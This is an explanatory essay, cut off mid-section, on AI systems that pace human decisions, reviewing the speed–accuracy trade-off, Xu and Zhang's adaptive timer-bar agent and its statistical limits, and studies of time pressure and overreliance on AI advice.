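# The ethics of AI systems that adjust how fast people decide

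## What does it mean for software to steer how fast a person decides?

Software can change how long a person takes over a decision by showing a timer, moving a deadline or imposing a wait. Some newer systems choose among such measures moment by moment, based on the person's recent behaviour. The operator, meaning the party that deploys the system and chooses what it optimises, usually justifies it as a way to improve performance. Performance can mean faster answers, more accurate answers or more correct answers per hour, and these goals often conflict.

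In *Cognitive Exoskeleton*, Xu and Zhang (2025) built a system that shows people a timed bar during some arithmetic questions. Participants had to judge, for example, whether 61 minus 26 divides evenly by 4. Before each question, a program took the participant's last ten response times and running average as input, and switched the bar on or left it off. The bar sat above the sum and grew by one unit a second. After five seconds it was full, and it then emptied and started again, with no other effect.

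### Deadlines, pacing cues and forced delays

The bar is a pacing cue, a signal that influences speed without enforcing a limit. Clocks and prompts can also be pacing cues. Xu and Zhang cite earlier work in which a virtual clock with an altered ticking rate raised people's productivity without their noticing.

A deadline is a time limit with a consequence for missing it. In *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans*, Murphy, Boonstra and Nieuwenhuis (2016) gave twenty-one people 1.4 seconds to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, and a late answer cost them ten times as much money as a wrong one.

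Cues and deadlines both create time pressure, the sense that one should decide sooner than one otherwise would. They differ in what a person loses by resisting. The student who ignores the bar loses nothing, while a participant who ignored the 1.4-second limit was penalized. But a person who doesn't know what happens when a bar fills may treat a harmless cue as a deadline.

A forced delay, by contrast, slows people down by setting a minimum wait before they can answer or see an AI's advice. For example, a "confirm" button might stay grey for ten seconds. Laboratory tasks often use a milder method, which penalizes haste but still lets people answer early. *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate* (Taylor, Brown and Evans, 2025) reports experiments in which anyone who answered within a quarter of a second saw the message "Too Fast!" and had to wait 1.5 seconds.

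Deadlines, cues and delays can be fixed or adaptive. An adaptive system chooses the next one based on the person's recent behaviour or the difficulty of the case. In an earlier experiment using the same kind of bar, reported in *Modelling human logical reasoning process in dynamic environmental stress with cognitive agents*, Xu and Zhang (2023) divided fifty people into groups. One group never saw the bar, one saw it on every question, one saw it on a random half of the questions, and one saw it according to a rule based on their past performance. Only the rule-based bar was adaptive, because the random bar, though just as unpredictable, did not depend on anything the person did.

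Personalised time limits are easy to confuse with adaptive ones. El Iskandarani and Riggs (2026), in *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior*, review visual search experiments in which some researchers gave everyone the same limit, such as three seconds, and others based each participant's limit on that person's untimed speed. Limits based on untimed speed are personalised, but they are adaptive only if they keep changing as the person works.

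### The speed–accuracy trade-off

Other things being equal, faster decisions contain more errors. Psychologists call this the speed–accuracy trade-off, and El Iskandarani and Riggs describe it as a consistent finding across many kinds of search task. Murphy and colleagues' deadline cut the median response time from 1.19 to 0.70 seconds, and accuracy fell from 86.8% to 77.8%. Instructions alone can have the same effect. In one experiment in *Humans Optimize Decision-Making by Delaying Decision Onset*, thirteen people averaged 593 milliseconds and 98% correct when told to stress accuracy, but 498 milliseconds and 90% correct when told to stress speed. Bai, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour*, found that readers under time pressure skipped more words and went back less often, then scored worse on comprehension questions and recalled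 less of the text.

The standard explanation is the drift-diffusion model, which treats a choice between two answers as a running tally. Evidence arrives in noisy pieces. The person adds up the evidence for one answer, subtracts the evidence for the other, and responds when the total reaches a threshold. Three quantities describe the process:

- the drift, v, is the average rate at which the tally moves towards the correct answer, so it is high when the question is easy or the person is good at it;
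- the noise, s, is the size of the random jitter around that movement;
- the thresholds sit at plus a and minus a, and a larger a means a more cautious person.

An error happens when the jitter carries the tally to the wrong threshold before the drift has carried it to the right one. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give the two formulas that follow from this (with different letters):

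accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(va/s²)

When the tally reaches a threshold, the odds that the answer is correct are exp(2va/s²) to 1, and the accuracy formula converts those odds into a proportion. The tally ends at plus a on correct trials and at minus a on errors, so its average end point is a multiplied by the difference between the proportion right and the proportion wrong. That difference equals tanh(va/s²). Dividing the average end point by the average speed, v, gives the average time.

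If v and s are both 1, a person with a threshold of 0.5 is right about 73% of the time and takes 0.23 units of time on average. Raising the threshold to 1 gives 88% accuracy in 0.76 units, and raising it to 1.5 gives 95% in 1.36. These numbers are illustrative, and a unit could be half a second or a minute. Extra caution improves accuracy less and less. The first increase in the threshold adds 15 percentage points for about half a unit of extra time, and the second adds 7 points for slightly more extra time.

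Suppose a timer makes a person settle for less evidence and changes nothing else. In the model, this lowers the threshold, which always reduces accuracy. Bogacz and colleagues show that no other decision procedure using the same evidence would be faster at the same accuracy, so in the model a timer cannot speed up the decision without making it less accurate.

Hurrying a person can therefore raise accuracy only if it also improves the gathering of evidence, for instance by making them concentrate. Keep the threshold at 1 and raise the drift from 1 to 1.2. Accuracy goes up to about 92% and decision time comes down to about 0.69, which is better on both counts. But a timer that sharpens attention will probably lower the threshold as well, and the two effects pull accuracy in opposite directions. With the noise unchanged, accuracy depends only on the product of v and a. If the drift rises to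 1.2 while the threshold slips to 0.83, accuracy stays at 88% and decisions take about 0.53 units instead of 0.76. An observer would see faster answers and no change in accuracy, and could not tell from the averages alone how much of the gain came from better concentration and how much from carelessness that happened to cancel it. (Response time also includes reading the question and pressing the button. Speeding those up costs no accuracy, but it adds none either.)

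Findings conflict on whether time pressure improves how people gather evidence, but on balance they do not favor timers. *Vision for the blind*, a paper on testing decision models, cites six studies in which telling people to hurry was associated with lower estimates of drift, meaning that people extracted worse evidence as well as demanding less of it. In *Dissociable mechanisms of speed-accuracy tradeoff during visual perceptual learning*, emphasizing accuracy raised both the threshold and drift, although it affected drift only early in training. By contrast, *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* found higher drift under limited time, using a related model with a separate tally for each option. Thresholds also fell in that experiment, which leaves choices more open to error.

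Speed and accuracy can improve together despite the trade-off between them, and the clearest case involved money. In *Reward Pays the Cost of Noise Reduction in Motor and Cognitive Control*, the 39 healthy participants moved their eyes to a target slightly sooner with 50 pence at stake than with nothing at stake (271 against 281 milliseconds), and a distractor caught their gaze less often. El Iskandarani and Riggs found something similar when people searched for objects in a virtual living room. Time pressure lowered accuracy, but a reward for finding the object restored some of it and shortened the search. Neither result shows that a timer alone would improve both speed and accuracy.

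The simple model, with its constant threshold, leaves out one effect of deadlines. As the deadline approaches, an answer based on little evidence becomes better than no answer. Karşılar, Simen and colleagues (2014), in *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines*, explain that a person who wants to maximise rewards should therefore lower the threshold during the trial. Murphy and colleagues' participants did this. Their late answers were much less accurate than their early ones, and at the deadline their estimated accuracy was 50.4%, about what guessing would give. But they lowered the threshold gradually, which gave up some accuracy sooner than the deadline required. The reward-maximising policy would have held the threshold nearly level and dropped it steeply near the end.

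Uncertainty about the limit makes this worse. According to the theory that Karşılar and colleagues set out to test, people who are less sure when a deadline will fall should start lowering their thresholds earlier. An adaptive system that keeps moving the deadline could create that uncertainty, which might make people less accurate even on questions that allow plenty of time. A pacing cue gives people no comparable reason to guess, provided they know that nothing happens when it runs out.

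Most of this evidence comes from choices that take about a second. Sums take longer and involve several steps, so a single tally with a single drift describes them more roughly. Xu and Zhang still use the drift-diffusion model to simulate people doing arithmetic, and they trained their system on those simulated people.

### Reward rate and the choice of target

The model describes how fast and how accurate decisions are at each threshold, but Bogacz and colleagues point out that the best threshold depends on what the decision maker wants. One popular goal is to maximize reward rate, the number of correct answers per unit of time. Reward rate is accuracy divided by the average length of a whole trial, including the time taken by everything other than deciding, such as reading the question, pressing the button and waiting for the next question.

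If each trial in the worked example includes one additional unit of such other time, the hasty person, who is right 73% of the time, produces about 0.59 correct answers per unit of time. The person who is right 88% of the time produces 0.50, and the most careful person, who is right 95% of the time, produces 0.40. Among these three, reward rate is higher when accuracy is lower. Bogacz and colleagues' equation gives a best threshold of about 0.40 in this example, at which the person would be right only 69% of the time. An operator who wants the most correct answers per hour and does not mind wrong ones would therefore hurry all three people.

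Small changes to the goal or the task reverse that advice, as these figures for the same three people show.

| Threshold | Accuracy | Correct answers per unit of time, 1 unit of other time | Correct answers per unit of time, 10 units of other time | Net score per unit of time, each error cancelling one correct answer, 1 unit of other time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.59 | 0.071 | 0.38 |
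| 1 | 88% | 0.50 | 0.082 | 0.43 |
| 1.5 | 95% | 0.40 | 0.084 | 0.38 |

When the rest of each trial takes ten units of time, deciding quickly saves only a small share of the trial and an error wastes a long one, so the most careful person scores highest. When each error cancels one correct answer, the person with the middle threshold scores highest. If each error cancelled five, the most careful person would lead by a wide margin and the hasty one would score below zero. The people and the questions are the same in all of these cases. Only the surrounding task or the penalty for an error changes, and that is enough to determine whether a system should hurry someone or slow them down.

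Maximising reward rate also produces odd behaviour on hard questions. If the evidence is worthless (v is zero), the policy that maximises reward rate is to guess at once and move on. That is sensible in a game with unlimited questions, but a poor rule for anyone whose hardest cases matter most.

People generally decide more slowly than they would if they maximized their reward rate. Bogacz, Hu and colleagues (2010), in *Do humans produce the speed–accuracy trade-off that maximizes reward rate?*, found that participants were on average slower and more accurate than the reward-rate policy, although the 30–50% who earned the most matched its predictions. Taylor and colleagues analyzed data from 341 students across three experiments and found excess caution in every group. Even students told to collect as many points per minute as they could, and in one experiment to ignore their errors, were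 too cautious. Participants generally moved closer to the reward-rate policy over successive blocks, which might reflect learning but could equally be due to boredom or fatigue.

How far people are from the best threshold depends on the task. Taylor and colleagues note that the earlier studies that found people close to it used designs in which caution was the best policy, such as those with long pauses after errors. Those people may have been close to the best threshold because they were cautious by default.

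This caution is excessive only relative to the speed that maximises reward rate. For an operator who cares about throughput, it may be a flaw that a well-designed timer could correct. But Bogacz and colleagues cite evidence that people care more about being right than about modest winnings, and a person with that preference who takes longer is doing what they set out to do. The best speed also depends on how the work is structured. Taylor and colleagues point out that people with a fixed number of questions and unlimited time get the most right by being extremely cautious, whereas people with a fixed amount of time get the most right by maximising reward rate. A worker with forty cases to review and an operator counting cases per hour can both be reasoning well and still want different speeds.

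Xu and Zhang's system had a simpler target than any of these. They trained it to shorten response times and gave no weight to accuracy, because they had told participants to put accuracy first and expected the bar to have little effect on accuracy. In the drift-diffusion model, a system that optimizes only for speed does best by lowering the threshold to zero, where every answer is an immediate guess. Participants kept the system from reaching that point by carefully following the instruction.

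## What did an adaptive time-pressure system do to people's speed and accuracy?

In two linked projects at the University of California San Diego, Songlin Xu and Xinyu Zhang developed the agent that switched the timed bar on and off. They first recorded how people did sums with and without the bar, and used the records to build a simulated person. In the second project, they trained the agent to hurry the simulated person and then tried it on students. The students became about 5% faster, but it is harder to tell whether they also became less accurate.

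The first project has had several titles. In *Modeling Human Cognition with a Hybrid Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Xu and Zhang (2023) proposed using it to generate synthetic data and to help design interventions that regulate people's thinking. Their 2023 paper on logical reasoning under stress is another version of the same work, and their final version, *CogReact* (2025), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The second project is *Cognitive Exoskeleton*.

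### The first experiment: four schedules for the bar

Xu and Zhang used six of the fifty people in the first experiment for a pilot and divided the other forty-four among the four groups. Thirty-six remained after two people withdrew, three did not finish, and the researchers removed three as extreme outliers. They each answered 300 questions a day for two days and were told to put accuracy first and then be as quick as possible. To measure changes in speed, Xu and Zhang split each day's questions into five blocks of sixty and compared the later blocks with the first.

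| When the bar appeared | People analysed | Average change in response time |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | −1.2% |
| When a rule called for it | 10 | −3.4% |
| On every question | 9 | −5.4% |
| On a random half of questions | 7 | −10.5% |

Accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups (p = 0.97).

The random bar appeared to work best, and Xu and Zhang suggest this is because people get used to a bar that is always there, but not to one they cannot predict. The evidence for this advantage is thin. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference was between the random group and the group with no bar (p = 0.039), so the experiment does not establish that random bars work better than constant or rule-based ones. The random group was also the smallest. If all four groups began with eleven people, it lost four, while each of the others lost one or two. With seven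 people left, one or two unusual ones could move the average a good deal, and individuals did vary a lot. Xu and Zhang report standard deviations of 2.1 to 2.5 percentage points, but their test statistics make sense only if those figures are standard errors, which would put the real standard deviation at about 6.5 points.

In the constant and random groups, the bar was already appearing during the first block, so the −10.5% measures how much people sped up after their first sixty questions with it. This comparison would miss any speedup the bar caused from the first question, and if the bar distracted people and slowed them at first, getting used to it would count as an improvement. Some of the speedup also came from practice, since people across all groups were on average about 3% faster than their starting pace in the second block and 7% faster in the fifth.

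The rule used for the rule-based group took accuracy into account, unlike the agent that came later. It kept the person's last twenty answers and showed the bar only if the person had been slow, had been slowing down and had been making too many mistakes. Two counters limited how often the bar could appear. Xu and Zhang call the rule conservative, and its small effect may mean only that people in this group rarely saw the bar. In *Cognitive Exoskeleton*, however, Xu and Zhang describe the same rule as removing the bar when performance drops, which is nearly the opposite. Readers would need to know which version the study used before judging whether a simple rule can match a trained agent.

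### Building a simulated person

Xu and Zhang wanted to replace the hand-written rule with one that a program could learn. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions, gets a numerical reward after each, and shifts towards those that earn more. This usually takes tens of thousands of attempts, which real people would need weeks to supply. The early attempts are also close to random, so the first participants would get badly chosen cues, and each change to the program's settings would require a new study. Training the program on a simulated person avoids these problems.

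The simulation works in four steps:

1. A neural network learns to do the sums. Given 61, 26 and 4, it has to produce the remainder, 3. It got 99.93% right on sums that Xu and Zhang had held back from its training. They wanted its internal activity more than its answers, because the 256 numbers it computes for each question might reflect how hard the question is.
2. Two simpler statistical models take those 256 numbers, along with the question's position in the session. One predicts whether a person will choose "True" or "False" and attaches a probability to the choice. The other predicts how long the person would take with no bar on the screen.
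3. An evidence tally, borrowed from the drift-diffusion model, joins the two predictions. It starts at 0.5 and climbs to the probability from step 2, and the climb lasts as long as the predicted response time.
4. A reinforcement-learning program adjusts the climb. Five times a second it receives an image of the bar and pushes the tally forward, holds it back or leaves it alone. It earns a reward when the resulting response time is closer to the real person's than the prediction from step 2 was.

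Suppose the second step predicts that someone will choose "False" with a probability of 0.9 after five seconds. The tally then has 25 frames to rise from 0.5 to 0.9. If it rose evenly and the bar increased the rise in each frame by a fifth, the tally would reach 0.9 after about 21 frames, and the simulated person would answer in 4.2 seconds instead of 5.

The answer would still be "False", because the simulator's second step picks the answer before the tally starts to move. The bar therefore affects only when the answer arrives. The standard drift-diffusion model has a second threshold, which a hasty person may reach by mistake, but this simulator has only one. Xu and Zhang chose this design because the first experiment had shown no effect on accuracy. They leave the interaction between accuracy and response time to future work.

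The simulator is rough even for response times. The version that Xu and Zhang used to train their agent missed real response times by 30% on average. Modelling the bar helped, since the second step alone had missed by about 37%, but the remaining error is about three times the 10.5% effect that the agent was supposed to produce. Errors on single questions can cancel out over a long session, so a simulator this noisy might still show correctly which schedules make people faster. It could also lead an agent to exploit quirks of the simulator that real people do not share.

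For the conference version, Xu and Zhang also tried the method on other cognitive tasks and under other environmental influences, to test how closely the simulator imitates people. In the lay summary of *CogReact* they present it as a step towards AI systems that understand how people think, and in their slides they speak of a "digital twin" of human cognition. But a simulator that closely imitated people's response times would not be a safe guide to pacing unless it also imitated their mistakes.

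### Training the agent to save time

The second program, which Xu and Zhang call the regulation agent, uses only response times to decide whether to show the bar. It gets no information about the question, the answer or whether the answer was right.

It earns a reward after each question and another at the end of the run:

reward for a question = initial response time − response time on that question

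reward at the end = (r − 0.1054) / 0.1054

The initial response time comes from the earlier data and represents how fast people work without the bar. The variable r is the proportional reduction in average response time over the whole run. The target of 0.1054 is the reduction in the first experiment's random group, which had the best earlier schedule, so the second formula gives a bonus for beating that schedule and a penalty for falling short.

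In practice, the agent's goal was to save as many seconds as it could, and the 10.54% target hardly affected it. If a simulated person's initial response time is 5 seconds and their average falls to 4.4 over 300 questions, the agent earns an average of 0.6 per question, or 180 in total. The reduction is 12%, so the final bonus adds only (0.12 − 0.1054) / 0.1054, or about 0.14. If the average falls only to 4.75, a 5% reduction, the agent receives a penalty of about 0.5 but still earns 75 from the individual questions.

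This reward gives a wrong answer after two seconds a higher score than a right answer after four. The agent could not learn that hurrying people might cause errors, because the simulated person was exactly as accurate with the bar as without it. Adding a penalty for errors to the reward would have changed nothing unless the simulated person also became less accurate when hurried, because every schedule would otherwise have incurred the same penalty.

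The agent could not learn this later from real people either. Training stabilized after about 50,000 simulated questions, and Xu and Zhang then used the agent on students without training it further. It still adapted to each student's response times, but the way it did so was fixed.

Xu and Zhang had a weak reason for leaving accuracy out. Their first experiment found no significant difference in accuracy among four small groups, thirty-six people in total. They built that null result into the simulator as an assumption, then used the simulator to train the agent. If the bar did cause a few extra errors that the first experiment was too small to detect, every later stage relied on a false assumption.

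Xu and Zhang also suggest that the trained agent might work unchanged on other cognitive tasks, since it needs only response times. But with only response times, the agent cannot distinguish a task where errors hardly matter from one where they are dangerous. If someone sorting photographs and someone checking prescriptions had the same response times, the agent would treat them identically.

### The test with students

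Xu and Zhang recruited eighty students with an average age of about twenty and lost one person's data to a technical fault. Everyone answered 100 questions with no bar and 100 in a session where the bar could appear. The agent controlled the bar for half of the students, while the others saw it at random on about half the questions in that session. Within each group, half the students did the session without the bar first, to balance the effects of practice and tiredness. Xu and Zhang again put accuracy first in their instructions and in how they paid people.

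Compared with their own sessions without the bar, students in the adaptive group answered an average of 0.297 seconds faster and those in the random group 0.094 seconds faster, a significant difference (p = 0.014). Response times fell by 5.3% and 1.1% respectively (p = 0.025 for the difference). The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.36 seconds for the adaptive bar's advantage over the random one, so it could be substantial or almost nothing. Over 100 questions, the average student saved about 30 seconds with the adaptive bar and 10 with the random bar. Some people in the adaptive group got no faster, and Xu and Zhang suggest that tuning the agent to each person might help them.

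The agent's gain was about half of what Xu and Zhang expected from the simulation, where it reached its 10.54% target. The random bar fell even further short of its earlier result, from a 10.5% reduction in the first experiment to 1.1% in the second. The two experiments used different baselines, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, Xu and Zhang chose the random bar as the comparison because it had been the best of the earlier schedules, and this time its effect was hard to distinguish from zero, so the agent outperformed a weaker comparison than they had intended.

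It is also unclear how much of the gain came from adapting to people, because the two groups saw the bar on different schedules. In the random group, it appeared on about half the questions throughout. In the adaptive group, it appeared on more than half of the first twenty questions, became much less common on the next twenty, and then slowly became more frequent again. Perhaps starting with many bars and then cutting back works well for everybody, in which case a fixed schedule could do the same without monitoring anyone. Researchers can test this by giving one person the bars that the agent chooses and giving a partner the identical sequence, whatever the partner does. If the partner speeds up just as much, the schedule is responsible rather than the adaptation.

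### What the accuracy result can support

Xu and Zhang found no significant difference in accuracy between the adaptive and random groups (p = 0.925). They think this is because students were told to put accuracy first, so they kept their accuracy high and let only their speed vary. That may well be right, but the result doesn't rule out a real loss of accuracy.

Both groups saw bars, and the test that Xu and Zhang report compared how much accuracy changed in each. If the bar had lowered accuracy by two percentage points in both groups, the difference between them would have been zero. The test therefore does not show whether the bar itself does harm, which would require checking whether accuracy fell between the session without the bar and the session with it. Xu and Zhang's first experiment did include people who never saw a bar, but only ten of them, and it measured changes from a first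 block in which other groups already had the bar.

The p-value of 0.925 means that if the two kinds of bar had the same effect on accuracy, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 92.5% of the time. The observed gap was therefore small compared with the noise in the data, but the noise could still have been large. An experiment with four people could easily produce the same p-value, and it would be too small to show that accuracy was unharmed.

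For a rough estimate of the noise, suppose students got 95% of the questions right, with 100 questions in each session. Luck alone would make an individual's score change by about 3 percentage points between sessions (one standard deviation). With about forty people per group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups would extend about 1.4 points in each direction, or further if real differences between students added to the variation. For someone who normally makes five errors per hundred questions, an extra 1.4 is an increase of more than a quarter.

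Theory predicts a smaller loss than that. The most careful person in the previous section's worked example had a threshold of 1.5 and was right 95% of the time. If that person decided 5% faster purely by settling for less evidence, their accuracy would fall by roughly half a percentage point. (The loss would be larger if reading the question and pressing the button took up much of the response time, because the whole saving would then have to come from a shorter period of thinking.) So even if the bar worked entirely by making students less careful, this experiment would probably have found no significant difference in accuracy. The result does count against a large loss of accuracy, at least relative to the random bar.

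Xu and Zhang's data cleaning may also have hidden some errors. They discarded answers given in under 0.8 seconds or after more than 10, on the grounds that people had hit a key by accident or let their minds wander. This is a common and sensible precaution, but someone who panics on seeing the bar and guesses can also answer in under 0.8 seconds, and such guesses would be wrong about half the time.

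To show that a bar leaves accuracy intact, researchers need an equivalence test. They start by assuming that the bar makes a difference large enough to matter, rather than no difference as in an ordinary test, and check whether the data rule that out. Before seeing the results, they choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant, say one percentage point. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −1 and +1. If they are concerned only about a loss of accuracy, they can test just that side, which requires somewhat fewer people.

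With the same assumptions as before, an equivalence test with a margin of one point would need about 160 people per group to have an 80% chance of success, four times as many as Xu and Zhang had. Asking each person more questions would also help, up to the point where people tire. Xu and Zhang have published their data, which might be enough to rule out a difference of two points between the adaptive and random bars. A two-point margin might be fine for practice sums, but it would be hard to defend for reading medical scans.

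### Attention, anxiety and the interviews

After each session the students rated their attention and anxiety on seven-point scales. The kind of bar made no significant difference to attention, but the order of the sessions did. Students reported more attention with the bar if they had it first and less if they had it second. The simplest explanation is that they were tired by the second session and paid less attention.

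The results for anxiety are less clear. Neither the order of the sessions nor the kind of bar had a significant overall effect. But when Xu and Zhang measured the change in anxiety as a percentage of each student's starting score, they found a significant interaction between session order and the kind of bar (p = 0.016), meaning that the gap between the adaptive and random groups depended on whether the bar came in the first or second session. Averaging over both orders can hide this difference, so the lack of an overall effect does not show that the adaptive bar was equally stressful for everyone.

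The interaction should also be read cautiously. Percentage changes on a seven-point scale depend heavily on the starting score, so a move from 1 to 2 is a 100% increase and a move from 6 to 7 is only 17%. With plain differences in scores, the interaction was not significant (p = 0.157). Xu and Zhang also ran twenty-four such tests across their four measures, and about one in twenty will be significant by chance. They note that most anxiety scores looked lower in the adaptive group, but the difference was not significant, and they suggest that a standard questionnaire might measure anxiety better than a single rating.

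In informal interviews afterwards, most students said that the bar made them feel pressed for time. One said that it motivated him to answer faster but also made him more anxious. Two people found it distracting, at least one of whom was in the random group. Participants also said they knew that nothing happened when the bar filled up, but they still tried to answer before it did, which made them faster and more stressed.

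The agent showed fewer bars after the first twenty questions. In an interview from an earlier pilot, a woman had said that the bar made her more anxious as she grew tired. Xu and Zhang infer that the agent had probably learned from the simulator that the bar becomes more stressful as a session goes on. But the simulator did not model anxiety, and the agent had no information about it. The agent could have responded to anxiety only where it changed response times, and a student whom the bar made both anxious and fast would have looked like a success.

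The same limitation applies to one use Xu and Zhang propose, an office timer that appears when someone is absent-minded and disappears when they are anxious. The timer would need a way to detect anxiety. Designing it would also require evidence about how people react over a working day, and the interviews conflict on this. Unlike the woman in the pilot, a woman in the adaptive group felt anxious when the bar first appeared and calmer once she had seen it a few more times, but her whole visit, including practice and rests, lasted no more than about half an hour.

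## When does slowing people down, or timing them differently, make them more accurate?

Xu and Zhang built their agent to save time, and students' accuracy did not measurably change. Other researchers have tried to raise accuracy, usually by slowing people down. In the drift-diffusion model, extra time helps only if a person would otherwise have answered on too little evidence and keeps gathering evidence during the delay. Disabling the answer button for ten seconds therefore doesn't help someone who has already worked out the answer.

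AI advice adds another reason to slow people down. A person who sees a recommendation first may accept it before looking at the case, and a pause could give them a chance to form their own view. But many systems that seem to control decision time actually control whether advice appears, what form it takes, and whether it comes before or after the person answers. Such a system can raise accuracy even if the change in decision time contributes nothing.

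### Warning people who answer too fast

Some people answer test and survey questions too quickly to have read them, especially when nothing depends on the result. Software can detect this from response times. Wise, Bhola and Yang (2006), in *Taking the Time to Improve the Validity of Low-Stakes Tests*, tried a computer-based test that warned students who were guessing rapidly. Students put more effort into this version than into an ordinary computer test, and their scores were a more valid measure of what they knew.

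*Reducing Speeding in Web Surveys by Providing Immediate Feedback* (Conrad, Tourangeau and colleagues, 2017) tested a message that encouraged people to slow down and answer carefully when they answered faster than a minimum time. Across six experiments, these prompts reduced speeding on later questions. They also made answers to simple arithmetic questions more accurate, but only in one subgroup. They did not noticeably increase the number of people who abandoned the survey.

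Even a warning that works well may barely raise the average score. Suppose a student guesses on 10 of 50 four-option questions, getting a quarter of them right, but would get 70% right by reading them properly. If a warning stops half the guessing, the student gains about 2.25 correct answers, or 4.5 percentage points. If only one student in ten guesses like this, the class average rises by less than half a point. A forced delay for everyone might achieve the same gain, but it would also slow the other nine students on every question.

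Warnings adapt in a simple way to how fast the person has just answered. Careful people won't get them as long as the threshold is well below normal reading time. A higher threshold would catch more guessers, but it would also flag people who are just quick. Anyone can avoid a warning by waiting without reading.

### Thinking before taking advice

A common mistake people make with an AI adviser is overreliance, which means accepting its advice when it is wrong. Park and colleagues (2019) tested a forced delay as a remedy in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*. They made people wait for the algorithm's prediction, which gave them time to think about the problem first. The people who waited became better at judging how accurate the algorithm was.

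In *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions", features that push people to reason for themselves before relying on an AI. One made people wait for the AI's advice, one showed it only if they asked, and one had them answer first and then decide whether to change their answer. As a group, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefits were greater for people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking.

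Making people wait is the only one of these methods that changes just the time they take. Asking them for a first answer also takes longer, but it changes what they do with that time. It can also backfire. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that experts who have already worked out an answer may pay less attention to advice, including good advice.

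Swaroop and colleagues then tested the opposite of a delay. Their participants chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying rules to the aliens' symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a correct but second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw two timers. One counted down the session, and the other counted down a "recommended" 60 seconds per alien, turned red at zero and then ran into negative numbers. Nothing happened to people who overran the 60 seconds, so this timer was a pacing cue.

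In the main experiment, 316 people worked for twenty minutes, with the timers throughout or without them. Choosing the best medicine scored 1, and choosing the second-best scored 0.5. Overreliance was the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people accepted.

| Help given | Score without / with timers | Seconds per alien without / with timers | Overreliance without / with timers |
|---|---|---|---|
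| None | 0.66 / 0.51 | 86 / 44 | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 / 0.74 | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 0.79 / 0.76 | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |

When the advice came first, the timers raised output from about 0.61 to 1.08 points a minute and lowered the average score by only 0.03. But people also accepted roughly seven more bad recommendations per hundred aliens (p = 0.008). The average score barely fell because following the AI was usually the right choice. With a less reliable AI, the same habit would lower the score more.

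An earlier experiment with 159 people switched the timers on and off every five minutes and found no significant rise in overreliance (p = 0.13). People who had worked with the timers stayed fast after the timers were switched off, which made the timed and untimed periods harder to compare. Xu and Zhang's test could have had the same problem, because half the students did the session with the bar first. If their faster pace carried over into the session without the bar, the test understated the bar's effect on speed.

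Swaroop and colleagues also looked for people whom slowing down might help. Another group in the main experiment had received a random mixture of no advice, advice first and advice after a first answer. Among the half of this group who overrelied most, accuracy on hard puzzles under time pressure was 70% with advice after a first answer and 55% with advice first. The other half were about as accurate either way, and advice after a first answer mostly made them slower. This suggests reserving the slower method for people who overrely and for hard questions. But the finding is exploratory and comes from small subgroups, and the researchers did not test this policy on new people. A system could at least identify people who overrely, because overreliance in the first half of a session predicted overreliance in the second.

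A timer's effect also depends on which stage of the decision it shortens. In a study by Cao and colleagues, described by Swaroop and colleagues, people answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the AI less, presumably because they stuck with their first answers. Giving them less time for the first answer had no consistent effect. A countdown can therefore lead people to rely too much on the AI in one interface and to neglect good advice in another.

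In one experiment in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) added a 30-second countdown to reasoning puzzles. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. The countdown made people working alone less accurate. Correct chatbot answers offset some of that loss, while incorrect ones lowered accuracy with or without the countdown. This suggests that removing time pressure would not be enough to stop people from accepting wrong answers.

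### More time where the AI is less confident

A system that can't tell which advice is wrong may still know which advice is doubtful. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, used this to decide how long people should spend on each case. They treat overreliance as a form of anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust too little. In their model, a person combines three sets of odds:

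final odds = (odds from the evidence)^α × (odds from the AI's advice)^β × (prior odds)^γ

Someone who weighs everything correctly has all three powers equal to 1, and someone anchored on the AI has a β above 1. Suppose the prior odds are even, the evidence about a student favours failing a course by 3 to 1, and the AI predicts a pass, with its advice worth 2 to 1. Correct weighing gives 3 to 2 in favour of failing. If β is 2, the advice counts as 4 to 1, and the person predicts a pass at 4 to 3.

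Moving away from an anchor takes effort, so Rastogi and colleagues expected people to be more accurate with more time. In their first experiment, 47 people saw an AI's prediction of whether a student would pass or fail, then made their own. Each case lasted 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds, and nobody could move on early. The researchers told people that the AI was 85% accurate, and deliberately reversed its prediction in 8 of the 36 cases, choosing ones where they expected people to know enough to notice the error.

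Extra time helped people catch errors planted by reversing the AI's predictions. They rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time with 10 seconds and 67% of the time with 25 seconds, an estimated gain of about 1 percentage point per extra second (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.8). Extra time did not make them noticeably more suspicious of the other predictions, which they rejected about 10% of the time however long they had.

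But the experiment did not compare a forced wait with letting people work at their own pace. Ten seconds was a tight limit, chosen because a pilot had suggested it was about the least anyone needed. Much of the benefit of 25 seconds may have come from not having to rush.

Giving every case 25 seconds would be expensive, so Rastogi and colleagues proposed a rule for dividing a fixed amount of time. Cases where the AI has high confidence get the minimum time, and cases where it has low confidence get all the time that this saves. They prove that the rule is optimal under an assumption with two parts:

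- on low-confidence cases, more time never makes people less accurate;
- on high-confidence cases, more time never makes people more accurate.

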